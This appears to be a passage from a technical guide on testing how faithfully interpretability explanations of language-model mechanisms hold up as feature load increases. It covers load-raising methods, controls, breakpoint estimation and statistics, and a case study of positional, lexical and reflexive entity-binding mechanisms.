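JSS ranges from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three answers.

| Mechanism's prediction | KL (bits) | JSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.83 |
| 1/3 each | 0.43 | 0.89 |

The second mechanism's top answer is correct, but its JSS is lower than that of a uniform guess because it is too confident. If the network becomes less certain as load rises, the JSS of a mechanism that always makes one firm prediction will fall even while its IIA stays the same.

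Gur-Arieh and colleagues use JSS to compare their mechanisms with the model after swaps. They first average the model's output over 150 swaps with the same positions, so the score describes average behaviour. If the model were certain of one answer in half the runs and of another in the rest, a mechanism predicting 50% for each would score 1 against the average but only 0.69 against any single run. Both the average and single-run scores are worth computing for a load curve.

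### Four ways to raise the load

Researchers can try to raise the load by putting more items in the input. Longer lists are easy to make and keep the task recognisable, but they don't necessarily raise k where the mechanism operates. Each token has its own activation vector, so a longer list may not increase the load on any one vector. Load rises at the last token only if the model gathers information about many entries there, and researchers have to measure whether it does. Longer lists also add more text and more possible answers, and make the task harder.

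**Extra feature directions.** A researcher can leave the prompt unchanged and add unrelated features directly to an activation:

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ,

where the v's are feature directions and the a's their strengths. This is the most direct test of interference, because the strengths and overlaps of the added features determine exactly how far any reading shifts. But the added features may never occur together in real text, and directions taken from an SAE may not be features of the network at all. A useful comparison adds combinations of features copied from real inputs.

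Activating more features also lengthens the activation vector. In the 400-feature layer, going from 4 active features to 40 increases its length from about 2 to about 6.3. Most language models rescale the vector to a standard length before each component reads it. Rescaling the longer vector back to length 2 would reduce a feature of strength 1 to 0.32 and interference from 0.55 to 0.17. A component with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would then fail to detect the feature because its signal had shrunk.

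**A narrower layer.** Training the same kind of network with fewer dimensions raises feature load, m/d, without changing the inputs. If the running example had 50 dimensions instead of 100, m/d would double to 8, and the lowest possible mean squared overlap would rise from 0.0075 to 0.0175. Typical interference at k = 4 would rise from 0.17 to 0.26. In practice, m may fall below 400, since toy networks drop features when they have too few dimensions. Each width also requires a newly trained network, which may solve the task differently, so the curve compares several networks instead of following one mechanism. This method needs several training runs at each width.

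**Sorting natural inputs by measured k** changes nothing inside the network, so every state is natural. But inputs with high k may also be longer, rarer or about different subjects. Comparing inputs that have the same task, length and difficulty but different k removes some of these differences. Errors in L0 move inputs into the wrong groups, which makes a sudden failure look gradual.

| Method | Load that changes | Main side effects |
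|---|---|---|
| More items | Features active across the text, and k at the tested token if it gathers them | Length, number of answers, difficulty |
| Extra directions | k and interference at one point in the network | Vector length, unnatural combinations |
| Narrower layer | Feature load and overlap | Features learned, accuracy, possibly the mechanism |
| Sorting by k | k as an SAE measures it | Subject, length, rarity |

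Because these methods have different side effects, a failure that appears at about the same level of interference under two of them is much stronger evidence than a smooth curve from one.

### Length, chance and vector length

To separate the number of items from the amount of text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 entries to the length of a 20-entry list with sentences that mention no entities. The pattern was close to that of the unpadded lists. But padding adds its own features and changes the distance between entries, so k also needs to be measured in the padded prompts.

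If prompts differ in length, mean ablation has to align their positions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) counts positions back from the final token, so that each activation is replaced by an average from a comparable position.

Chance agreement falls as the options multiply. Suppose a mechanism is right on 40% of swaps, and on the rest its prediction matches the network's answer only by luck. With 3 possible answers, agreement is 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.60. With 20 it is 0.43, although the mechanism is exactly as good. If c is the chance rate, the correction

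(agreement − c) / (1 − c)

gives 0.40 in both cases. The chance rate is 1/n only if all n answers are equally likely. A better estimate comes from shuffling the mechanism's predictions among inputs at the same load. Another option is to compare the right answer with the same number of alternatives at every load.

A distribution score needs its own baseline because a uniform guess does not score zero. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests with 20 entries, a uniform guess had a JSS of 0.44 to 0.57, depending on which part of an entry was the answer.

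Adding features also lengthens the activation vector, so a control should add the same length without adding interference. In place of the 36 extra features above, the control can add a single vector of length 6, at right angles to both the activation and the mechanism's readout vectors. If fidelity drops just as far, interference in the mechanism's readings is not the cause.

### Failing at the task and succeeding by another route

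When fidelity falls, the network may be making errors the mechanism does not predict, or it may be getting the right answer in another way. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a circuit agrees with the model separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. On IOI with mean ablation, four circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5% of GPT-2 small's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. The best-known circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

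Combining the two rates can create a false load effect. If a circuit matches 99% of correct answers and 15% of errors at every load, its overall agreement is 98% when the model's accuracy is 99%, but 74% when accuracy drops to 70%. Agreement falls only because the model makes more errors.

One option is to score the mechanism only on inputs the model answers correctly, as Li, Tan and colleagues do to separate failures of interpretation from failures at the task. As load rises, this filter removes more inputs, probably including those on which interference did the most damage, so the mechanism could look robust on the inputs that remain. Plotting accuracy and both agreement rates avoids this problem.

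Zhang and colleagues also traced part of the gap to components missing from the circuit. They searched for attention heads, which move information between tokens, that would recover the lost errors when restored. Restoring 63 selected combinations of head and position raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% on new data, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Errors at high load may likewise have a specific cause that a larger mechanism could include.

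Close decisions, where the margin between the top two answers is small, are another possible explanation, because a small disturbance can reverse them. In one test on science questions, a circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the model's errors. It matched 54.9% of the errors. On IOI, the gap between correct answers and errors persisted after this adjustment. If higher load makes decisions closer, scores at different loads should be compared at similar margins.

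Swaps are needed to detect when a model reaches the right answer by a different mechanism, because both mechanisms give the same output on an unmodified input. If accuracy stays high while the positional mechanism's IIA falls, the model is probably relying on something else. The answers after the swap can identify the alternative, as "ale" and "pie" do in the example above.

### Random mechanisms and sampling noise

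A mechanism's score is hard to interpret without the score of a random mechanism of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. A load experiment needs this comparison at every load level, because random circuits may also get worse as inputs become more crowded. For interchange interventions, the equivalent comparison is with the same number of random directions, or with a map trained by the same procedure on a network with random weights.

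Small differences in score between loads may be noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) repeatedly resampled test sets of 200 prompts and re-scored the same circuits. Resampling alone produced a median difference of 5.6 percentage points. In one case the difference was about 122 points because the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same.

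### When one SAE supplies both axes

Many mechanisms are circuits of SAE latents. If the same SAE is also used to measure load, its errors alone can produce a load curve. With a TopK SAE, fidelity can fall on crowded inputs just because the SAE omits more of their features, whether or not the mechanism is right. Its L0 is also nearly fixed, so L0 can't distinguish crowded inputs from sparse ones.

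On unfamiliar text, an SAE that lets the number of active latents vary might instead activate many spurious latents and reconstruct the activation badly. Measured load would then be high and fidelity low, even if the network was representing few features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that analysis tools impose their own cutoffs, such as sparsity and dictionary size, which may not match the network's.

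One check is to run the network on the full SAE reconstruction, with every latent kept. Suppose the mechanism's faithfulness drops from 0.90 at low load to 0.60 at high load, and the full reconstruction's drops from 0.97 to 0.65. The mechanism retains 93% of the full reconstruction's faithfulness at low load and 92% at high load, so nearly all of the decline comes from the SAE.

A cleaner design measures load and fidelity from different sources. Load can be measured by the number of items or added directions, and fidelity by swapping raw activations. If both measurements must use SAEs, two different SAEs are better than one, although SAEs trained on the same activations may miss the same features.

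### A step-by-step protocol

1. **Write down the mechanism.** Specify the output it predicts for every input and every swap, along with the components or directions involved. Fit these on low-load inputs and then leave them unchanged.
2. **Choose which load to vary.** For k or interference, use longer inputs, added directions or sorted natural inputs. For m/d, train networks of several widths. Pick a range that extends beyond the load at which theory predicts errors.
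3. **Build matched inputs.** Keep length and wording similar across loads, vary the position of the queried item at random, and pair each base with a source at the same load. Use at least a few hundred inputs per level, and more where the network makes few errors.
4. **Measure the load where the mechanism reads.** Record k, the estimated interference on its readout vectors and the activation's length at that token. Use a tool that plays no part in the fidelity score.
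5. **Record the network's own performance.** At each load, report accuracy and the margin between the top two answers.
6. **Score fidelity in at least two ways.** Include interchange interventions. For a circuit, add both mean and same-load resample ablation, with scores for correct answers and errors kept apart.
7. **Run the controls at every load.** These are the chance baseline, random mechanisms of equal size, the vector-length control and, where an SAE is involved, its full reconstruction.
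8. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Resample the inputs at each load, and the training runs too if the networks differ. Keep the individual scores as well as the averages, since fitting a curve and choosing a failure threshold both depend on their spread.
9. **Repeat with another way of raising the load.** Plot both sets of results against estimated interference. If the mechanism fails at very different values, look first at the side effects of each method.

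## Locating the breakpoint

Once a mechanism has a fidelity score at each load, we can summarize the curve of fidelity against load by its breakpoint, the load beyond which the explanation should not be relied on. Different definitions of the breakpoint can give very different answers for the same curve.

### Three definitions

Write F(k) for the fidelity at load k. Borobia and colleagues score a reader by how often it identifies the full set of active features. Their breakpoint is the largest load up to which this rate stays at 95% or more:

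k₉₅ = largest tested k such that F(k′) ≥ 0.95 for every tested k′ ≤ k.

The condition on lower loads matters when a curve dips and recovers. If F is 0.98, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.80 at loads of 5, 10, 15 and 20, k₉₅ is 5, although the score at 15 is also above 95%.

The same condition makes k₉₅ sensitive to noise. Suppose the true rate is 96% at each of ten loads, and a researcher tests 100 inputs at each. Each measured rate has a 21% chance of falling below 95%, so there is a 91% chance that at least one does and the breakpoint is placed too low. With 1,000 inputs per load, the chance is still about 40%. Fitting a curve that never rises with load, then finding where it crosses 95%, removes much of this problem.

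Borobia and colleagues call k₉₅ "blunt" because it moves only in whole steps. They compared each trained network's output layer with a linear probe fitted to the same activations. At 50 dimensions, k₉₅ did not distinguish the two, but the area under the success curve was larger for the output layer in 19 of 20 networks, by 0.0053 on average. A tie could also mean that both had failed. Of the 103 networks where they tied, 60 were the L² networks that neither could read, so both scored zero.

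A second option is to fit an S-shaped curve and take its midpoint:

F(k) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp((k − k₅₀)/s)).

U is the fidelity at low load, L is the level to which it eventually falls, and s sets how gradual the fall is. The midpoint k₅₀ is the load at which fidelity is halfway between U and L. Its estimate uses all the data, so it is less sensitive to one noisy point, but a mechanism may become unreliable at a much lower load. For example, with U = 1, L = 0.2, k₅₀ = 30 and s = 5, fidelity drops below 95% at a load of about 16.

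The S-curve's symmetry is also an assumption. Li and colleagues derive the exact shape of the transition for neurons that compute AND, and it is lopsided. As load rises, success falls gradually at first and then steeply. Simulated success rates at the centre of their formula were between 29.5% and 34%, so a fitted midpoint would not match the theoretical threshold.

The third definition is the joint between two straight lines:

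F(k) = β₀ + β₁k + β₂(k − ψ)₊,

where (k − ψ)₊ is zero up to the load ψ and k − ψ beyond it. The slope is β₁ before the joint and β₁ + β₂ after it. *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia* uses this equation to test whether an epidemic changed speed. To find the joint, one can fit the two lines for every candidate ψ and keep the one with the smallest squared error, as *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) does for dates. Faster algorithms start from a guess and can get stuck, so the swine fever study started from seven different values and kept the best fit.

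Two lines that meet at a joint can describe a curve that is flat and then declines. If fidelity also levels off at the bottom, the fit needs a second joint, because a single one may land at either end of the drop. The slope may also change gradually rather than at a sharp joint. Toms and Lesperance (2003), in *Piecewise regression*, compare the sharp joint with three smooth versions. One of them, the bent cable, connects the lines with a section of a parabola whose width is estimated from the data. A wide bend suggests that no single load should be called the breakpoint.

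A fixed level is the most useful of the three for deciding when to trust an explanation, because the user knows what score to expect at loads below the breakpoint. The right level depends on the score. A mechanism whose fidelity is 0.88 even at the lowest load never reaches 0.95, so a researcher might set the level at 0.80, or at 90% of the low-load value, before seeing the curve.

### An interval for the breakpoint

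The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the breakpoint under all three definitions. Each repetition draws a new sample of inputs with replacement at each load, recomputes the curve, and finds the breakpoint again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the breakpoints forms the interval. Inputs built from the same template should stay together in the resampling, since they are not independent. If the curve covers several trained networks, each repetition should resample the networks first and then the inputs within each.

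Some resamples may have no crossing within the tested range. Dropping them would make the interval too narrow, so they should count as "above the highest load tested". If they make up more than 2.5% of all resamples, the interval has no upper limit.

The precision of the crossing depends on how steeply the curve falls. With 190 successes in 200 inputs, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 91% to 97%. If fidelity falls by 0.7 percentage points for each extra active feature, an error of 3 points moves the crossing by more than four features, but if fidelity falls by 15 points per feature, the same error moves the crossing by only 0.2 features. Vompa estimates failure rates only from settings with at least 100 observed failures, which keeps the relative error to about 10%. At a success rate of 95%, observing 100 failures takes 2,000 inputs per load.

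### Testing for a break

A two-piece fit always returns a joint, whether or not the curve has one. An ordinary significance test on the change in slope, β₂, is misleading here because the fit has already searched for the place where the slopes differ most. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016), which looks for a bend in the relation between the period and brightness of pulsating stars, uses a test that the statistician Davies published in 1987. For a change in one direction, its p-value is at most

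Φ(−M) + V exp(−M²/2) / √(8π),

where M is the largest test statistic among the candidate joints, V is the total of the statistic's ups and downs from one candidate to the next, and Φ is the normal distribution function. If M is 2.5 and V is 3, the bound is 0.032, while a test that ignored the search would give 0.006. Muggeo, in *davies.test*, the manual page for a common software version, notes that the test is slightly conservative because it reports this upper bound.

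The Davies test checks the hypothesis that the slope is the same on both sides of a possible breakpoint, as Muggeo (2012) explains in *Interpretation of davies.test() in segmented package* to a user whose data followed an S-shaped curve. A smooth S-curve also violates that hypothesis, so a low p-value is evidence against a decline at a constant rate, but it doesn't show that the slope changes abruptly.

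*Robust bent line regression* (2016) fits one slope, measures how closely the leftover errors follow a bend at each candidate location, and compares the largest result with what random numbers produce. It too tests a bend only against a single slope.

A two-piece fit to a smooth curve also puts its joint in a predictable place. If fidelity declines as 1 − ck², which has no break, and the tested loads are evenly spaced from zero, the best fit puts the joint exactly in the middle of the tested range, at 20 if the loads go up to 40 and at 40 if they go up to 80. Daily, Hitt and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect in *Experimental and environmental factors affect spurious detection of ecological thresholds*, where they applied three common threshold detectors to simulated stream communities that changed linearly. For two of the detectors, the rate of false detections depended mainly on settings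 the user chose. The location of the reported thresholds depended mainly on how the samples were spread along the environmental gradient.

To test a break against a smooth decline, one has to fit both:

1. Fit the two-piece line and an S-curve to the same data, and record how much better the two-piece line fits.
2. Simulate many datasets from the fitted S-curve, with the same loads and the same number of inputs at each.
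3. Fit both models to every simulated dataset and record the same difference.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one.

Repeating the test with the two models' roles reversed shows whether the data could have ruled out a break. If neither model can be rejected, the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Extending the tested range is another simple check, since a real breakpoint should stay in the same place.

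### How the score can create or move the break

The layer with 400 features in 100 dimensions shows how much depends on the score. Its interference has a variance of 0.0075k, and the reader marks a feature as present when the reading exceeds 0.5. Under a normal approximation, one reading is wrong with probability

1 − Φ(0.5/√(0.0075k)).

If errors are independent, the chance that all 400 readings are right is the chance for one reading raised to the power of 400.

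| k | One reading correct | All 400 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.998% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 84% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 95.2% | almost 0 |
| 13 | 94.5% | almost 0 |
| 40 | 82% | almost 0 |

By the 95% rule, the breakpoint is at a k of 12 for a single reading and 2 for all 400, although the layer, the inputs and the reader are the same. The gap is wider under the midpoint rule. The all-correct curve is halfway down at a k of about 4, while single-reading accuracy is halfway through its fall towards 50% at about 73.

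These figures depend on the approximations. The independence assumption matters little at k = 2, where the chance of any error is at most 400 times the chance of an error on a single feature, or 0.9%. The assumption of a normal distribution matters more. If every overlap had the same size, 0.087, five active features could add at most 0.43 to a reading, and the layer would make no errors up to k = 5. At k = 6, the contributions could reach 0.52, and an average input would have about six false detections. The all-correct score would then break at 5 instead of 2, and the break would be sharp partly because of the code's geometry.

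The single-reading score has a different weakness. At k = 12, a reader that marked every feature as absent would be right 97% of the time and would beat the real reader, which finds nearly all 12 active features but adds about 19 false detections. Averaging the accuracy on present features with the accuracy on absent ones avoids this problem, because a reader that always answers "absent" then scores 50%.

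A similar argument about exponents is central to the debate over how language models improve with size. Researchers had reported emergent abilities, which seem to be missing in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability about p^L, which can rise steeply while p improves slowly.

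*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden improvements come from the choice of metric, using the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. Counting wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match made the sudden improvement smooth. Adding more test problems showed that models that had seemed to score zero were above chance. On the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions.

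Interchange intervention accuracy can also create a break, because it counts only whether the top answer matches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such scores as the probability that a continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. Here, that quantity could be the margin by which the network prefers the predicted answer after a swap. If the margin shrinks steadily with load and varies little between inputs, accuracy stays near 1 until the margin reaches zero, then collapses. Plotting the margin shows the decline before it affects accuracy.

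Later work found jumps that persist under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Their knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with model size and the mixing ratio, even when measured by validation loss.

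Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unknown which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. According to the survey, Krakauer and colleagues go further and argue that a performance curve alone, smooth or abrupt, can never settle this. All this work concerns model size rather than load, but the arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores is the same for both. A break that disappears under a continuous score came from the metric, while one that remains is a reason to look for a change inside the network by intervening at loads on both sides of the break.

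An all-or-nothing score may still be the right one. If a mechanism needs ten readings to be correct at the same time, the relevant measure is the chance that all ten are. The breakpoint then depends on how many readings the mechanism needs, so a mechanism that needs only one will have a different breakpoint.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

Knowing that one network has a breakpoint at k = 12 does little to predict where another's will be, unless load is measured in a way that is comparable across networks. Researchers can look for such a measure by plotting the curves of several networks against each candidate and checking which one makes the curves overlap. Physicists use this technique, called data collapse, to find the variable that controls a transition.

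The following calculation gives the load at which success falls to 95% in three layers. It uses random feature directions, with each feature read along its own direction, so interference has a variance of k/d.

| Score | d | m | k at 95% | k/d | k ln m / d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1,000 | 4,000 | 92 | 0.092 | 0.77 |
| One reading | 4,000 | 16,000 | 370 | 0.092 | 0.89 |
| One reading | 4,000 | 256,000 | 370 | 0.092 | 1.15 |
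| All readings | 1,000 | 4,000 | 14.1 | 0.0141 | 0.117 |
| All readings | 4,000 | 16,000 | 49.1 | 0.0123 | 0.119 |
| All readings | 4,000 | 256,000 | 38.9 | 0.0097 | 0.121 |

Using k alone as the axis does not line up the layers for either score. Using k/d lines them up exactly when the score covers one reading, but leaves a spread of 45% when it covers all readings. Using k ln m / d reduces that spread to under 4%. The right axis therefore depends on the score as well as the network, and there is no reason to expect a mechanism that reads a single feature to align on k ln m / d.

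If all the networks have the same d and m, the test can't distinguish the first three candidates, because they differ only by a constant factor and align the curves equally well. Separating k/d from k log m / d requires a large change in m, because the logarithm grows slowly. Going from 4,000 features to 16,000 raises log m by only 17%. The comparison should cover whole curves, for example by measuring how far apart they are at fidelities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. It also helps to leave one network out when choosing the axis and then check whether its curve aligns with the others, since an axis with adjustable exponents can align almost any three curves.

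Varying the size of an SAE's dictionary changes the estimate of m, and often of k, but not the network. If the breakpoint moves when only the dictionary changes, the shift comes from the SAE. Varying the width of the network tests the load measure itself.

Even with the right axis, curves from small and large networks can share a breakpoint without coinciding. Li and colleagues simulated four kinds of logic gate and divided each layer's width by the width that theory predicts it needs. At k = 1,024, no gate succeeded on more than 3.8% of inputs at 0.9 times the predicted width, while success rates ranged from 82.7 to 97.9% at 1.2 times. The curves clustered in the same place but became steeper as k grew.

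The networks of Borobia and colleagues provide a case where alignment fails in an informative way. If their frontiers, the loads at which linear readout of the worst feature fails, grew with the square root of d, dividing them by √d would give the same value at every width:

| d | Random directions | Trained with L⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| 100 | 0.443 | 0.602 |
| 200 | 0.441 | 0.568 |
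| 400 | 0.445 | 0.526 |

The random codes agree to within about 1.5%, while the trained ones fall by 17%. Something besides width therefore differs between the trained networks, possibly how completely they were trained.

The axes on which the curves fail to align help narrow down the cause. If the curves align on measured interference but not on k/d, the networks probably differ in how much their features overlap or in which features occur together. If they align on neither, the interference estimate may be poor, as when an SAE misses many features on crowded inputs. Something other than interference in the mechanism's readings may also make it fail. For example, the network might switch to another mechanism at a particular list length, in which case the curves would align on the number of items.

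### Averages, gaps and extrapolation

An average curve can look smooth even when every individual curve has a sharp break. Suppose a mechanism works perfectly in each of several networks up to some load and then fails completely, with breakpoints spread evenly from 10 to 50. The average falls in a nearly straight line and reaches 50% at a load of 30.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed this with model size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose more gradually because a growing share of seeds succeeded. The two groups remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous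 score based on the loss of the worst token.

The same split appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after its last layers were reinitialised 80 times and it was trained further on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice data. A dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, rejected a single peak even when the score was a continuous loss (p < 0.001). This is a reason to fit the breakpoint of a load curve separately for each network and type of prompt, and to plot the distribution of scores at each load as well as the mean.

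Averaging can also create a break. Suppose a mechanism has a fidelity of 0.95 on short prompts and 0.70 on long ones, regardless of load. If all inputs below k = 20 are short and all those above it are long, the combined curve drops by 0.25 at k = 20, even though separate curves for short and long prompts would both be flat.

The bootstrap doesn't account for gaps between the tested loads. If a mechanism passes at k = 20 and fails at k = 40, and no load in between is tested, k₉₅ may come out as 20 in every resample. The interval then has zero width, even though the data show only that the crossing is somewhere between 20 and 40. Testing few loads also makes a gradual decline look sudden and leaves few points for checking a fit, since the S-curve and the two-piece line each have four adjustable values. A practical approach is to test widely spaced loads first, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80,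 and then use fresh inputs to test closely spaced loads around the drop.

If fidelity is still 0.97 at the highest load tested, the breakpoint is above that load and should not be estimated by extrapolating a fitted curve. Borobia and colleagues show how unreliable such estimates can be. They fitted power laws to the frontiers of their trained and random networks, and the curves meet at about 3,039 dimensions, where the benefit of training would disappear. They do not offer this as a prediction, because their widest network had 400 dimensions and other formulas that fit equally well move the meeting point by a factor of two.

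### What to report

A published load curve should show the score at each load with its interval, and list enough detail for someone else to find the breakpoint again. An invented example for one mechanism might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fidelity score | Interchange intervention accuracy, 2,000 pairs per load |
| Chance level | 0.09, from shuffled predictions |
| Load measure | k at the last token, from an SAE that is not part of the mechanism |
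| Loads tested | Nine levels from 5 to 60 |
| Breakpoint | Accuracy stays at 0.90 or more up to k = 20 (95% interval 15 to 25) |
| Shape | An S-curve fits as well as a two-piece line, and the answer margin shrinks steadily |
| Spread | Breakpoints of 10 to 35 across eight types of prompt |
| The network's own accuracy | 0.98 at k = 5 and 0.81 at k = 60 |
| Ordinary inputs above the breakpoint | 7% |

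The area under the curve is a useful second measure because it reflects differences too small to move the breakpoint. It depends on the range of loads, so only areas from curves that cover the same range can be compared.

The last row connects the curve to ordinary use. If fidelity averages 0.95 up to the breakpoint and 0.60 beyond it, overall fidelity is about 0.93 when 7% of inputs lie beyond the breakpoint and about 0.78 when half do. Users can use the curve to calculate the figure for their own inputs, provided that load affects the mechanism in the same way on those inputs.

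## What load curves from trained networks show

The most detailed load curve for a mechanism in trained language models comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' list task, in which a model reads a list of who loves what and answers a question about one entry. The positional mechanism worked well in studies with two or three entries but predicted answers poorly in two studies with seven entries. With 20 entries, it explains only about 20% of answers about entries in the middle of the list, where the model relies mainly on two other mechanisms.

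### Three ways to find an answer

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then the question "What does Tim love?" With the positional mechanism, it works out that Tim is in the fourth entry and retrieves the item from there. With the lexical mechanism, it uses the name "Tim" to retrieve the item paired with it. With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a stored pointer back to the word "tea".

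The reflexive mechanism is not redundant, because of word order. In these models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the list, so the token "Tim" holds no information about tea, and a search for the name that goes with tea would fail. But the later token "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim", which the model can then retrieve to answer the question.

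The swaps between lists make each mechanism predict a different answer. But the reflexive prediction is also the correct answer to the source question, so the state might have held a finished answer instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source list so that its answer, for example "cod", did not appear in the base list. When they swapped states at the layer used for their main swaps, the model did not answer "cod", which is expected if the state held a pointer to an item missing from the base list. When they swapped one layer later, it did answer "cod", so the model can name an item that isn't in the list.

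The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks, which cover subjects such as objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and variables in Python code. In nine of the ten tasks, each entry has three items instead of two. The pattern was similar in all these tests, including when the researchers randomly varied the wording of each entry.

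### From 3 entries to 20

With 20 entries, the positional mechanism still controls the answer when it points to the first or last entry. For entries in between, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms have more influence. The reflexive mechanism dominates if the answer comes first within its entry, the lexical mechanism dominates if it comes last, and the two mix if it is in the middle. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicts are only a few entries away from the position that the swap inserted, so positional information in the middle of the list is still present but imprecise.

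To trace the curve, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swaps at list lengths from 3 to 20 with the two models that had done all ten tasks. The positional mechanism stayed effective at both ends of the list at every length, but it lost influence in the middle as the list grew. They describe this as a trend and do not name a length at which the mechanism stops working.

Averaging over positions would exaggerate the decline, because a longer list has a larger share of middle entries. If the positional mechanism explained 95% of answers at the two ends and 20% everywhere else, regardless of list length, its average would still fall from 70% with 3 entries to 27.5% with 20. The separate curves for middle positions also fall, which is better evidence of a decline.

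The padding test, which lengthened shorter lists to match a list of 20, suggests that the number of entries is the main cause. Extreme length also matters. When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between entries, about 10,000 in total, the lexical mechanism lost influence. Positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first entry, but remained stronger in the second half.

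Measurements inside the models are consistent with blurring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to identify an entry's position from the activations in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 entries. The probes became less accurate as the lists grew, and the activations for middle entries overlapped while those for the first and last stayed separate. Part of the drop in accuracy is expected because guessing is right 20% of the time with 5 positions and 5% with 20, but this does not explain the contrast between the middle and the ends.

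It is less clear that crowding causes the blur. The model might represent positions along a curve with limited resolution, so that neighbouring entries are hard to tell apart even when few other features are active. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models. Wider layers could explain this, but larger models also differ in depth and in what they have learned. Measuring interference on the positional reading at each list length would help decide between these explanations.

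### A handover that accuracy does not reveal

The change of mechanism does not necessarily cause wrong answers. In one set of tests, Gemma 2 2B answered 98% of questions correctly before the researchers intervened. When they ran swaps that made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same entry, the model consistently gave that entry's item. The mechanisms always agree on an ordinary prompt, so an imprecise position and a precise pointer are together enough to find the right answer.

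The model can fall back on the positional mechanism. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed, the model used position alone, and its answers scattered around the position that the swap had inserted.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If they point to entries P, L and R, the score of entry i is

score(i) = a · N(i; P, σ²) + b_L · [i = L] + c_R · [i = R],

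where N is a bell curve centred on P, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on P, and the weights b and c depend on the entry to which their mechanism points. Converting the scores to probabilities gives a prediction for the model's answer after a swap.

They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on the music task with 20 entries. They used 70% of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of P, L and R for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the predicted and actual distributions for each position of the answer within its entry.

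| Prediction | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position as a single sharp peak | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Sharp position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
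| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's abstract reports the full formula's average score of 0.95 as "95% agreement". This score measures the similarity of probability distributions and doesn't mean the formula gets 95% of answers right. The older account, which uses only a sharp position, does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on one entry. On the same task with Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.94 and the older account 0.53 to 0.56.

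Removing the positional term lowers the similarity by more than a quarter, so the old explanation was more incomplete than wrong. The full formula has 44 adjustable values, far fewer than the thousands of distributions, and it did well on combinations held out from the fit. But all the data come from lists of length 20. To find the load at which this richer explanation fails, one would fix its form and weights at one list length and test it at others.

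Training also affects which mechanism a model uses at a given load. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of swap to lists of up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images mainly matched the objects' content, even though the test was in text. Two models can therefore have different breakpoints for the positional mechanism because one of them hardly uses it.

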